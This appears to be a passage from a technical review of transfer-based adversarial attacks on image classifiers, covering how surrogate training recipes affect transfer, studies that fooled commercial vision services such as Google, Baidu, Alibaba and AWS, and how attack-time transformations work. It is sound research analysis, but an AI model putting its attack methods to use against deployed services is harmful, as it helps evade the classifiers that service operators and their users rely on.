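In gender classification, the average effect is small and positive, with borderline statistical significance. Mao and colleagues describe the interactions between surrogate choices as "highly chaotic" and conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

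Differences in how the networks were retrained may explain part of the pattern. For object classification, Mao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each pretrained network, so augmentation could not change the features that determine most of the input gradient. For gender classification, they retrained the whole network, and augmentation helped pretrained surrogates most. This difference doesn't explain why the matching rate for objects fell by 1.2 points in pretrained surrogates.

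The gain of 1.1 points for object surrogates trained from scratch fits the idea that augmentation helps when data are scarce. These networks were trained on about 4,000 photographs, while the laboratory surrogates that Cutout harmed were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

### What the null result can exclude

Taken at face value, the regression gives a narrow range for the true average effect, from about −0.6 to +1.4 points (estimate 0.4, standard error 0.5). The average success rate was 14%, so a fall of one-tenth would be 1.4 points, which the data would appear to rule out.

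However, the standard error is probably too small, because it treats the 648 success rates as independent when they come from only 18 trained networks, six of them augmented and six raw. If networks trained in the same way from different random starting points typically differ from their average by one point, this variation alone gives the comparison a standard error of about 0.6 points. For networks trained from scratch, with three on each side, it would be about 0.8, so the gain of 1.1 points could also be chance. Mao and colleagues caution that their regressions show correlations, not causes. This is less of a problem for augmentation, because they decided which networks to augment, but they trained too few networks to measure a small effect.

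The average also includes cases where augmentation could have little effect. Half of the object surrogates had fixed features. Three of the nine attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, and these rarely fooled the services. The regression estimates put their success rate at only about 2% on Alibaba and AWS.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues casts more doubt on how much the surrogate mattered. Without using gradients, they shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, and repeated this up to 1,000 times per image until the surrogate made a mistake. The table compares the misclassification rates, in percent, of these images with those of the average attack and FGSM. The FGSM rates are estimates from the regression.

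| Service | All nine attacks | FGSM | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | about 30 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | about 26 | 36.7 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | about 14 | 25.4 |
| AWS | 7.1 | about 14 | 16.5 |

Random noise beat FGSM on all four services. The comparison may be biased toward the noise, because an image on which random noise fools the surrogate is probably easy to misclassify anyway. But at this budget, much of the success seems to have come from the size of the perturbation, whose Euclidean length correlated with the misclassification rate at more than 0.8. Augmentation can affect transfer only by changing the perturbation's direction, so an experiment in which direction matters little cannot show much about augmentation's effect.

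The study therefore gives good evidence that these six operations, used together, had no large effect on simple attacks with a large budget. It does not show whether they would matter with a stronger attack at 8/255 or 16/255. It also gives only weak evidence about strong colour changes, because the colour jitter was so mild.

### The conflicting results of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues used Mao and colleagues' code to send adversarial images from their ImageNette surrogates to AWS, Baidu and Alibaba. They write that the results "contradict" the finding that augmentation and adversarial training are not strongly correlated with transfer. The table gives percentage success rates at 16/255 for five of the six combinations of service and attack type. The last row shows results for a surrogate trained with SAM and input gradient regularisation.

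| Surrogate's training | AWS, untargeted | Baidu, untargeted | AWS, targeted | Baidu, targeted | Alibaba, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4 | 53.8 | 23.8 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| Cutout | 13.0 | 48.4 | 26.4 | 16.8 | 6.8 |
| Label smoothing | 12.0 | 43.0 | 23.0 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| Mixup | 10.8 | 39.6 | 23.8 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| CutMix | 10.8 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| SAM and input gradient regularisation | 28.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 28.0 | 18.0 |

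Mixup and CutMix lowered untargeted success on all three services, and CutMix reduced it by more than a third on Baidu. Zhang and colleagues base their claim about augmentation on these two methods. Mao and colleagues tested neither, and Zhang and colleagues did not test colour jitter, rotation, shift or flip as augmentations. Because the two studies have no augmentation in common, both sets of results can be correct.

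Cutout is the fairest comparison with Mao and colleagues' operations, because both leave the labels unchanged. It lowered untargeted success on Baidu from 53.8% to 48.4% but changed it by only 0.4 points on AWS. At 8/255, success fell from 30.0% to 27.2% on Baidu and rose from 9.4% to 9.6% on AWS. Targeted success at 16/255 was slightly higher with Cutout on all three services. These results resemble Mao and colleagues' small and inconsistent effects more than they contradict them.

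Even the drop on Baidu may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each rate comes from 500 images and that the drop amounts to 27 images. With samples of that size, the difference between two rates would have a standard error of about 3 points, although using the same photographs for both surrogates reduces it. Differences between training runs, which were several points in the laboratory tests, add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for the commercial services and do not state the strength of Cutout.

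On AWS, targeted success was higher than untargeted success, the reverse of the usual order. For the standard surrogate, targeted success rose only from 23.0% to 23.8% when the budget doubled. Many of these matches may have occurred because AWS returned a general label that happened to fit the attacker's class. Scoring that counts many accidental matches as successes would hide differences between surrogates.

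The disagreement over adversarial training is more substantial, because both studies tested it. Mao and colleagues found a gain of 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues found that on Alibaba, at 16/255, attacks from a surrogate trained against perturbations of Euclidean length 1 succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the standard surrogate. Training against perturbations of length 5 gave 60.0%. On Baidu at 8/255, the length-5 surrogate did worse than the standard one, at 22.2% against 30.0%. An experiment with a single training strength could therefore find a gain, a loss or no difference. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* also found that the target matters. Undefended surrogates did better on average against undefended targets, and defended surrogates against defended ones, but an attacker does not know whether a commercial service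 is defended.

### Newer tests on commercial services

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have attacked a commercial service with surrogates that differ in their training-time augmentation. Researchers still use these services as targets, but they vary the attack instead. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attacked Baidu Cloud with 60 images from one Inception-v3 surrogate and beat competing methods by at least 5%, which could be as few as three images if it means percentage points. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) includes tests on Baidu and Alibaba, but its method changes the surrogate's computations during the attack, not its training. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes a targeted attack that led Google Cloud Vision to label one image "American lobster" with 0.89 confidence.

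Scoring rules differ between studies. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* uses two criteria for success, one requiring that the correct label is not the top prediction and the other that it is not among the top five. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) counts an attack on Google as successful if the attacker's label, or one close in meaning, appears anywhere in the returned list. By this rule, attacks using several surrogates together had average success rates of up to 70%. Mao and colleagues reported a matching rate of 10% for Google, but they discarded labels below 50% confidence and used older attacks, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

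A more informative experiment would keep Mao and colleagues' design but train every layer of the surrogates, use several networks per setting and lower the perturbation budget to 16/255. It would also test random noise of the same size to show how much of the attacks' success depends on the surrogate.

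## Publicly released models trained with RandAugment and similar recipes

Most attackers download a surrogate instead of training one, so its publisher has already chosen the augmentation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that most earlier work on transfer attacks used off-the-shelf models. They took their own ten surrogates from timm, an open-source collection of PyTorch image classifiers. Publishers usually choose a training recipe for its clean accuracy, and newer recipes often include strong augmentation. An attacker who downloads a recent classifier may therefore be using a surrogate trained with RandAugment without having chosen that augmentation.

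Testing released models takes far fewer resources than training new ones, but released models rarely differ only in augmentation. The comparison most relevant to RandAugment involves vision transformers.

### Two recipes for the same vision transformer

Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. Vision transformers have far fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they need more training data or more augmentation to reach the same accuracy. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *How to train your ViT?* that extra computing time combined with augmentation and regularisation could improve a model as much as training on up to ten times more data.

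Earlier studies had found that perturbations crafted on vision transformers transfer less well than those crafted on convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this dependence is part of the reason. They reason that because transformers are hard to train, people pretrain them on a large dataset and fine-tune them with strong augmentation, and that the altered training data then lower the surrogate's gradient similarity with the target.

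They tested this on four ImageNet classifiers from timm: two versions each of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and ViT-B/32 divides it into 49 patches of 32 × 32. The standard version of each model was pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with mixup and RandAugment. The other version was trained from scratch on ImageNet with SAM.

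Zhang and colleagues crafted untargeted perturbations with PGD at 16/255 and tested them on six convolutional networks, some of them adversarially trained. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Surrogate | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer to DenseNet-121 | Average transfer to six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2 | 69.9 | 60.6 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7 | 35.7 | 39.3 |
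| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7 | 55.8 | 55.0 |

Adversarial examples from the SAM version transferred better to every target at both patch sizes. The advantage ranged from 10.9 to 32.3 points and was largest for examples transferred from ViT-B/16 to DenseNet-121.

In both pairs the less accurate model was the better surrogate. The standard ViT-B/32 and the SAM ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy, but their transfer rates to DenseNet-121 are 35.7% and 69.9%. They also differ in patch size, but that made almost no difference to transfer from the standard models. Clean accuracy is therefore of little use to an attacker choosing among these four models.

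Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted tests at 16/255 can overstate transfer, because a perturbation that large may lower accuracy just by damaging the image. They recommend untargeted attacks at 4/255, supplemented by targeted attacks at 16/255. Such damage should raise both surrogates' success rates, so it is unlikely to have created the 32-point gap between them. Repeating the comparison at 4/255 would show how large the gap is when the perturbation's direction matters more.

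### What else separates the two recipes

The two versions differ in almost everything that could affect transfer.

| | Standard version | SAM version |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | on a large dataset | none |
| Training on ImageNet | fine-tuning | from scratch |
| Strong augmentation | mixup and RandAugment | none |
| Training objective | low loss at the final weights | low loss at the final weights and around them |
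| Accuracy of ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 80.2% |

SAM alone could explain a gap of this size. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates with and without SAM on the same images and labels. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, SAM raised transfer to ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 97.5% and transfer to VGG-16 from 71.4% to 94.3%. These gains of 18 and 23 points are close to the average gains of 22 and 16 points for the two transformers. This comparison is only suggestive because the architecture, dataset and budget all differ. On ImageNette, SAM was usually less effective than input gradient regularisation, so its benefit varies.

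Transformers may also have more to gain from SAM than ResNets do. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, found that transformers converged to extremely sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. When trained from scratch, the transformers they smoothed with SAM outperformed ResNets of similar size.

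Mixup is another likely cause, since it greatly lowered gradient similarity in the CIFAR-10 experiments and, unlike RandAugment, changes labels. Pretraining could also matter, even without augmentation, if training on a different distribution lowers gradient similarity, because a large pretraining dataset has different images and classes.

It is unclear at which stage of training the augmentation had its effect. Zhang and colleagues say that mixup and RandAugment were used in fine-tuning. However, the standard weights probably come from Steiner and colleagues, one of whom, Ross Wightman, created timm. That group used augmentation and regularisation while pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, so RandAugment may have affected the features from the start. If so, an attacker who only adds RandAugment when fine-tuning a plain pretrained model would be following a quite different procedure.

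With PGD, the standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 in timm are much worse surrogates than their SAM versions, but this comparison of whole recipes does not isolate the effect of RandAugment. The results would look much the same if RandAugment lowered transfer by ten points, did nothing, or helped a little but was outweighed by mixup and the lack of SAM. The comparison also does not test the mechanism Zhang and colleagues proposed, because they measured success rates for the transformers but not gradient similarity.

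A clean test would be to train ViT-B/16 from scratch, without mixup, with neither SAM nor RandAugment, with each alone, and with both. Reusing existing networks would take less compute. Steiner and colleagues studied how augmentation, data, model size and computing time interact, which required training transformers of the same size with different amounts of augmentation. Crafting perturbations on a matched pair of these would come much closer to isolating the effect of augmentation than comparing a standard transformer with one trained with SAM.

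### Weak surrogates or weak attacks

Another explanation for poor transfer from transformers is that the usual attacks do not exploit them fully. Zhang and colleagues present their view as parallel to this explanation and do not claim to refute it.

Results from Li and colleagues support the weak-attack explanation. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 8/255 and measured the average accuracy of nine other models on the attacked images. With plain I-FGSM, accuracy was 87.8% on images crafted on ResNet-50 and 90.3% on images crafted on ViT-B, so the ResNet was the slightly better surrogate. When they combined a form of momentum with four kinds of random change to the image or perturbation at each step, accuracy fell to 35.7% for the ResNet-50 images and 32.7% for the ViT-B images. The transformer was then the better surrogate, although neither model's weights had changed.

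In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, transfer also depended heavily on the attack. They ran several attacks designed for transformers on one ViT surrogate, and success rates against ResNet-50 ranged from 24.6% to 76.8%. That spread is wider than the gap between the standard and SAM versions of ViT-B/16 on any target.

Neither set of results explains why a SAM transformer does better than a standard one under the same attack, so both explanations could be partly right. A surrogate's advantage under PGD also may not carry over to stronger attacks. When Li and colleagues used I-FGSM, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a far better surrogate than the ordinary one, leaving the targets 47.5% accuracy instead of 87.8%. With the stronger attack it was worse, leaving them 43.0% instead of 35.7%. Zhang and colleagues ran only one stronger test, which added diverse inputs and momentum,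 and the SAM transformers remained better surrogates in it.

### One architecture, several sets of weights

Li and colleagues' ten surrogates include three transformers with the same architecture, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B. The DeiT recipe uses stronger augmentation than the original ViT recipe, and BEiT was pretrained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that the targets retained under attack. The "self-ensemble" attack also uses predictions made from the transformer's intermediate layers.

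| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-B | BEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 90.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Momentum and random transformations | 32.7 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| The same with self-ensemble | 35.9 | 18.6 | 24.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude from differences like these that the training procedure can play a crucial role in transfer. In their results, however, the differences depend heavily on the attack. The three models are practically equal as surrogates with I-FGSM, but DeiT-B is the weakest with random transformations and the strongest by a wide margin with self-ensemble. DeiT's heavier augmentation therefore has no consistent effect here. The models also differ in pretraining, and because each average leaves out the surrogate itself, the three columns do not cover exactly the same nine targets.

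Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared many more recipes. They used transfer to measure how alike two networks are. Let $t_{A\to B}$ be the percentage of images that fool $B$ after an attack on $A$, counting only images that both networks originally label correctly. Apart from a small floor that keeps the logarithm finite, their score is

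$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\frac{t_{A\to B}+t_{B\to A}}{2}.$$

If attacks always transfer in both directions, the score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The attacks used PGD with 50 steps at 8/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images.

To separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture, they collected three sets each of ResNet-50 and ViT-S (a smaller vision transformer) networks. Networks in the first set differed only in their random starting point, those in the second in settings such as the learning rate, and those in the third in the whole training recipe. The third set included 22 ResNet-50s, of which five used Cutout, mixup, CutMix or variants of these, ten came from a collection of optimised recipes, and two were trained using a billion-scale set of unlabelled images. The seven ViT-S recipes included the original, several versions of DeiT's and three kinds of training without labels.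 The table gives average scores, with the approximate corresponding transfer rates in brackets.

| Networks compared | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starting points | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Different optimiser settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Different training recipes | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| 69 different architectures | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

An attacker who guesses the target's architecture correctly but not its recipe can thus lose more than half of the transfer. The gap between recipes is still smaller than the gap between architectures. The last row slightly overstates the effect of architecture, because the 69 networks also differ in parts of their training.

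The score averages the two directions, so an attacker can't use it to choose a recipe. If attacks from $A$ fool $B$ 60% of the time and attacks from $B$ fool $A$ 10% of the time, the score is the same as for two networks that fool each other 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found such an imbalance on CIFAR-10, where a standard surrogate fooled a CutMix target far more often than strong CutMix surrogates fooled standard targets. When Hwang and colleagues measured only the attacks from one network on the others, the result had a correlation of 0.82 with the two-way score. That leaves considerable room for imbalance, because the one-way figure is half of the two-way average.

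Their 22 ResNet-50s would still suit a direct test. Reporting the two directions separately for the standard network and the five augmented ones would repeat much of Zhang and colleagues' experiment on full ImageNet. It would not isolate the effect of RandAugment, because none of those five networks used RandAugment alone.

Architecture usually matters more for transfer than training does, but adversarial training is an exception, and Hwang and colleagues left adversarially trained networks out. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between robust and non-robust models of the same architecture, and stronger transfer between robust models even when their architectures differ. Ordinary augmentation recipes seem to divide networks less sharply than adversarial training does.

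### Old and new ResNet-50 weights

PyTorch's torchvision library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, the usual surrogate in this field. The newer set was trained with TrivialAugment, mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, a much longer schedule and weight averaging, and reaches about 81% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the older set. Older code that asks for a pretrained model gets the old weights, while code that asks for the default weights gets the new ones. Two researchers can therefore both report "a ResNet-50 from torchvision" but have used different weights.

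Wang and colleagues recommend the default weights for evaluating transfer attacks, arguing that the updated networks use stronger augmentation and are more robust. This makes sense for targets, because newer networks are closer to what people now deploy. But the default weights may make worse surrogates, because the new recipe includes Mixup and CutMix, each of which greatly reduced transfer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary labels.

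A researcher who switches both the surrogate and the target to new weights at once will probably see lower success rates but will not know whether the target became harder to fool or the surrogate became worse. Testing all four combinations of old and new surrogate with old and new target would separate these effects. As of December 2026, no study appears to have published that comparison, although it needs only two downloads and no training. A large difference between the two surrogates would reflect the whole training recipe, not augmentation alone, but attackers could still use it to choose a surrogate. A small difference would suggest that strong augmentation harms full ImageNet surrogates less than the CIFAR-10 results imply.

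### Which surrogates recent studies use

Recent studies still identify their surrogates mainly by architecture rather than by training recipe. In their main comparisons, for example, Wang and colleagues craft most perturbations on a ResNet-50, use a ViT for attacks designed for transformers, and attack four convolutional networks together in ensemble tests.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) draws its surrogates from a pool of 20 pretrained PyTorch models, all convolutional, including several sizes of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. Most of these architectures predate RandAugment. An attack tuned on such a pool may behave differently on surrogates trained with modern recipes. Any transformers trained with strong augmentation appear only among the targets.

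*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) attacks four surrogates together: ViT-T, DeiT-T, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. ViT-T and DeiT-T are tiny transformers of essentially the same design that differ mainly in their training recipes. Hwang and colleagues' ViT-S results suggest that including both still helps, because attacks transfer only about 31% of the time between networks with the same architecture but different recipes, against 67% when only the random initialization differs. Part of this ensemble's benefit may therefore come from mixing recipes, which a list of architectures does not show.

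*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that even if a company keeps its model private, public models trained with the same published strategy can serve as surrogates for it. The study's evidence concerns adversarial training and other methods designed for robustness, so it does not establish the same risk for a target trained with RandAugment. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training the surrogate with the target's Cutout augmentation barely improved transfer.

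Reporting the recipe takes little space. Hwang and colleagues list the source of each group of downloaded weights in an appendix, and for many of them timm's exact name for the file. Other researchers can then look up the augmentation used to train a surrogate and group published success rates by recipe, which they cannot do from names like "ResNet-50" and "ViT-B" alone.

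## How attack-time transformations work

An attack-time transformation alters the images on which the attacker computes the input gradient and leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. Most of these attacks run the same loop but differ in which transformations they use and how many transformed copies of the image they make at each step.

### One step of the attack

Suppose the attacker has reached image $x^t$. The next step goes as follows.

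1. Draw $m$ transformations and apply each one to $x^t$.
2. Run the surrogate on every copy and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that copy's pixels.
3. Pull each gradient back through its transformation to the pixels of $x^t$.
4. Average the $m$ gradients, and use the average in place of the single gradient in the momentum update.

The pull-back in step 3 is the chain rule. If $z=T(x)$ and $D_T$ is the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to $x$, then

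$$\nabla_x L(T(x)) = D_T^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z).$$

If $T$ shifts the image three pixels to the right, the pull-back moves the gradient three pixels to the left. If $T$ halves every pixel value, the pull-back halves the gradient. If $T$ blanks out a square, that copy contributes zero gradient to the pixels under the square.

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with their weighted average. Let $h$ be the sum of the gradient over the three output channels. The pulled-back gradients for red, green and blue are then $\omega_R h$, $\omega_G h$ and $\omega_B h$, which all have the same sign because the weights are positive. An attack that used only greyscale copies would raise or lower a pixel's three values together, so it could not exploit any unusual response of the surrogate to small colour differences.

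Computation time grows with the number of copies because each needs its own gradient. Yun and colleagues measured 0.72 seconds per image for an attack with five copies per step and 40 seconds for one with 165.

### Diverse inputs

The diverse inputs attack of Xie and colleagues uses only one copy per step. With probability $p$ the copy is a randomly resized and padded version of the image, and otherwise it is the image itself:

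$$T(x;p)=\begin{cases}T(x) & \text{with probability } p\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

The attack transforms its input with probability $p$ at each step, and the default is $p=0.5$. The transformation resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random width from 299 to 329 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 330 × 330 at a random position. This gives 11,439 possible inputs, but all the changes are mild because the photograph always fills at least 90% of the frame's width. Raising $p$ to 1 improved transfer but lowered success on the surrogate, because the attack then never used the original image. Resizing and padding transferred better than rotation or flipping.

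With one copy per step, momentum averages the gradients from different random draws by combining them in a running total. The table shows success rates in percent at a budget of 15/255 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last target is an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several other models.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
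| I-FGSM | 14.8 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Diverse inputs | 35.5 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| Momentum | 36.6 | 27.5 | 4.7 |
| Diverse inputs and momentum (DIM) | 63.9 | 47.9 | 7.0 |

On the two ordinary targets, diverse inputs helped about as much as momentum or somewhat less, and combining them worked far better than using either alone. On the adversarially trained target, even the combination rarely succeeded.

### Translation invariance

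That failure was the starting point for Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They observed that defended networks base their predictions on different regions of the image from ordinary networks, and looked for perturbations that depend less on the regions the surrogate uses. Their attack maximises a weighted sum of the loss over shifted copies. Along a single row of pixels, with $T_s$ a shift of $s$ pixels to the right, the objective is

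$$\sum_{s=-k}^{k} w_s\,L(T_s(x)).$$

Pulling each gradient back means shifting it the opposite way, so the gradient of this sum at the current image is

$$\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\big(\nabla L\,\big|_{T_s(x)}\big).$$

This needs $2k+1$ gradients for a row, and $(2k+1)^2$ for an image shifted both ways. The shortcut is to assume that for small shifts the surrogate's gradient is about the same at the shifted image as at the original, $\nabla L|_{T_s(x)}\approx\nabla L|_{x}$. Then every term uses the same gradient, and the sum becomes a weighted average of shifted versions of it, which is a convolution with a kernel $W$ made of the weights:

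$$\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}(\nabla L|_x)=W*\nabla L|_x.$$

For example, suppose a row of five pixels has gradient (8, −4, 6, 2, −6) in arbitrary units, and the shifts are −1, 0 and 1 with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. When the image moves one pixel to the right, the first pixel lands where the second was, so under the assumption its gradient is the second pixel's, −4.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
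|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted image, weight 1/2 | 8 | −4 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| Image shifted right, weight 1/4 | −4 | 6 | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Image shifted left, weight 1/4 | 0 | 8 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

Sliding the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) along the original gradient gives the same bottom row directly. For example, the second pixel's gradient becomes $8/4-4/2+6/4=1.5$. Its sign has changed from negative to positive, so the attack now raises that pixel's value along with its neighbours'.

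Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, but exact invariance implies that the gradient shifts with the image, while the shortcut requires it to stay in place. If $L(T_s(x))=L(x)$ for every image, differentiating both sides gives $\nabla L|_{T_s(x)}=T_s(\nabla L|_x)$. Shifting this gradient back recovers the original, so every copy gives (8, −4, 6, 2, −6), apart from pixels lost at the edge, and so does the average. Dong and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the loss, which stayed similar under shifts of up to ten pixels, but they did not measure the gradient.

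The method is probably better understood as blurring the gradient, which removes fine detail from the perturbation. Yin and colleagues showed with wave-pattern tests that adversarially trained networks are mostly vulnerable to low frequencies. The blur would therefore explain why the method helps against defended targets even if the assumption behind it is poor.

Dong and colleagues compared a uniform kernel with two that give larger shifts less weight, and the uniform one did worst. Their default is a 15 × 15 pixel Gaussian kernel ($k=7$), with weights proportional to $\exp(-(i^2+j^2)/2\sigma^2)$ for a shift of $i$ and $j$ pixels. The method computes one gradient instead of one for each of the 225 shifts. They set $\sigma=k/\sqrt3$, about 4 pixels, and explain that this makes the kernel's radius three standard deviations, but that would require $\sigma=k/3$, about 2.3 pixels. Implementations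 can therefore blur by quite different amounts, depending on which value they use. For ordinary targets, they used a 7 × 7 kernel. The other defaults are a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding the blur to DIM raised the success rate from 13.0% to 37.4% against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and from 9.7% to 38.3% against a defence that removes noise from the input. The combined attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average when it used four surrogates together.

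### Scale invariance

Lin and colleagues average the loss over copies with smaller pixel values:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}L(S_i(x)),\qquad S_i(x)=x/2^i,\qquad m=5.$$

A pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the five copies. The image size does not change, although "scaling" in other attacks often means resizing.

"Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks" uses copies of the image scaled by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, because the loss was roughly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The last factor, 0.0625, is outside that range and smaller than any the paper tested. By the chain rule, each copy's gradient is also multiplied by its factor, so a dim copy has little influence unless the surrogate's gradient on it is unusually large. If scaling did not change the loss at all, the larger gradients on the dim copies would cancel these factors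 exactly, and the extra copies would add nothing.

### The three methods in one benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks from ResNet-50 with momentum, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Their overall averages include success on the surrogate, so the table excludes surrogate results and separates seven ordinarily trained targets from five defences. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Seven ordinary targets | Five defences |
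|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Translation invariance | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Scale invariance | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Diverse inputs | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks of the image | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| Transformations with random perturbations (OPS) | 96.5 | 82.0 |

Blurring the gradient made attacks more successful against defences and slightly less successful against ordinary networks, as expected from the low-frequency explanation. The diverse inputs method did well against both while computing a single gradient per step.

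The last two rows are newer attacks, and they show how much an attacker can improve transfer from the same ResNet-50 by changing only the transformations. The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step. Wang and colleagues note that some attacks that use several copies of the image do no better than a version of diverse inputs that averages over several resizing factors.

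### Why averaging smooths the gradient

Yun and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the gains. If the surrogate's gradient changes sharply from one step to the next, the attack probably follows peculiarities of the surrogate. Averaging over random copies makes the gradient change more slowly, which they prove for additive Gaussian noise.

Let $f=\nabla_x L$ and suppose its length never exceeds $K$. Averaging over noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel gives

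$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\eta)]=\int f(t)\,\varphi_\sigma(t-x)\,dt,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density. The variable $x$ now appears only inside the density, so we can differentiate $\hat f$ even where $f$ jumps. Moving $x$ in a direction $u$ of length 1 changes the density at the rate $\frac{u\cdot(t-x)}{\sigma^2}\varphi_\sigma(t-x)$. The rate of change of $\hat f$ is therefore at most

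$$\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot\eta|=\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{K}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi},$$

because $u\cdot\eta$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

Yun and colleagues print $\sigma^2$ in the denominator instead of $\sigma$ because they evaluate the last integral in their proof, $\int_0^\infty s\,e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}ds$, as $\sigma$ when it equals $\sigma^2$. The two versions agree at $\sigma=1$, the case they prove separately.

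The loss $K|x|$ on a single pixel confirms the corrected rate. Its gradient jumps from $-K$ to $K$ at zero. After averaging over the noise, the gradient's slope at zero is $2K$ times the noise density there, or $2K/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which equals the corrected bound. So no bound that falls faster than $1/\sigma$ can hold for every loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is less than 1, and the printed bound is true but too loose, by a factor of 20 at $\sigma=0.05$. For $\sigma$ above 1 it is false. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the limit on the gradient's rate of change rather than quartering it.

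The theorem supports the direction of the effect but not its size, because even the corrected bound is too loose to constrain a real attack. A step of 1.6/255 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image has a Euclidean length of about 2.4. At $\sigma=0.05$, the bound allows the averaged gradient to change by up to $39K$ over that step, but a gradient of length at most $K$ can never change by more than $2K$. The bound is tighter than this limit only at noise levels above about 0.97, which is almost the whole range of pixel values.

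Another theorem extends the result to additive noise from other distributions with density $g$. Its condition bounds the size of $\int\nabla g$, which is zero for any smooth density that decays to zero at infinity, and its proof incorrectly bounds the integral of an absolute value by the absolute value of the integral. The argument works if the condition instead bounds $\int|u\cdot\nabla g|$ for every direction $u$.

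With that repair, the theorem covers noise that the attacker draws independently of the image and adds to every pixel. Most attack-time transformations are not of this kind:

- Resizing, shifting, rotating and cropping change each image by an amount that depends on its content. A uniformly grey image does not change at all when it is shifted.
- Scale invariance, contrast and saturation multiply pixel values, and scale invariance uses five fixed factors with no randomness.
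- Greyscale conversion gives the same output every time.
- Cutout and CutMix replace pixels, so the original values there have no effect on the copy.
- A random brightness shift is additive, but it moves the image in only one direction and can smooth the loss only along it.

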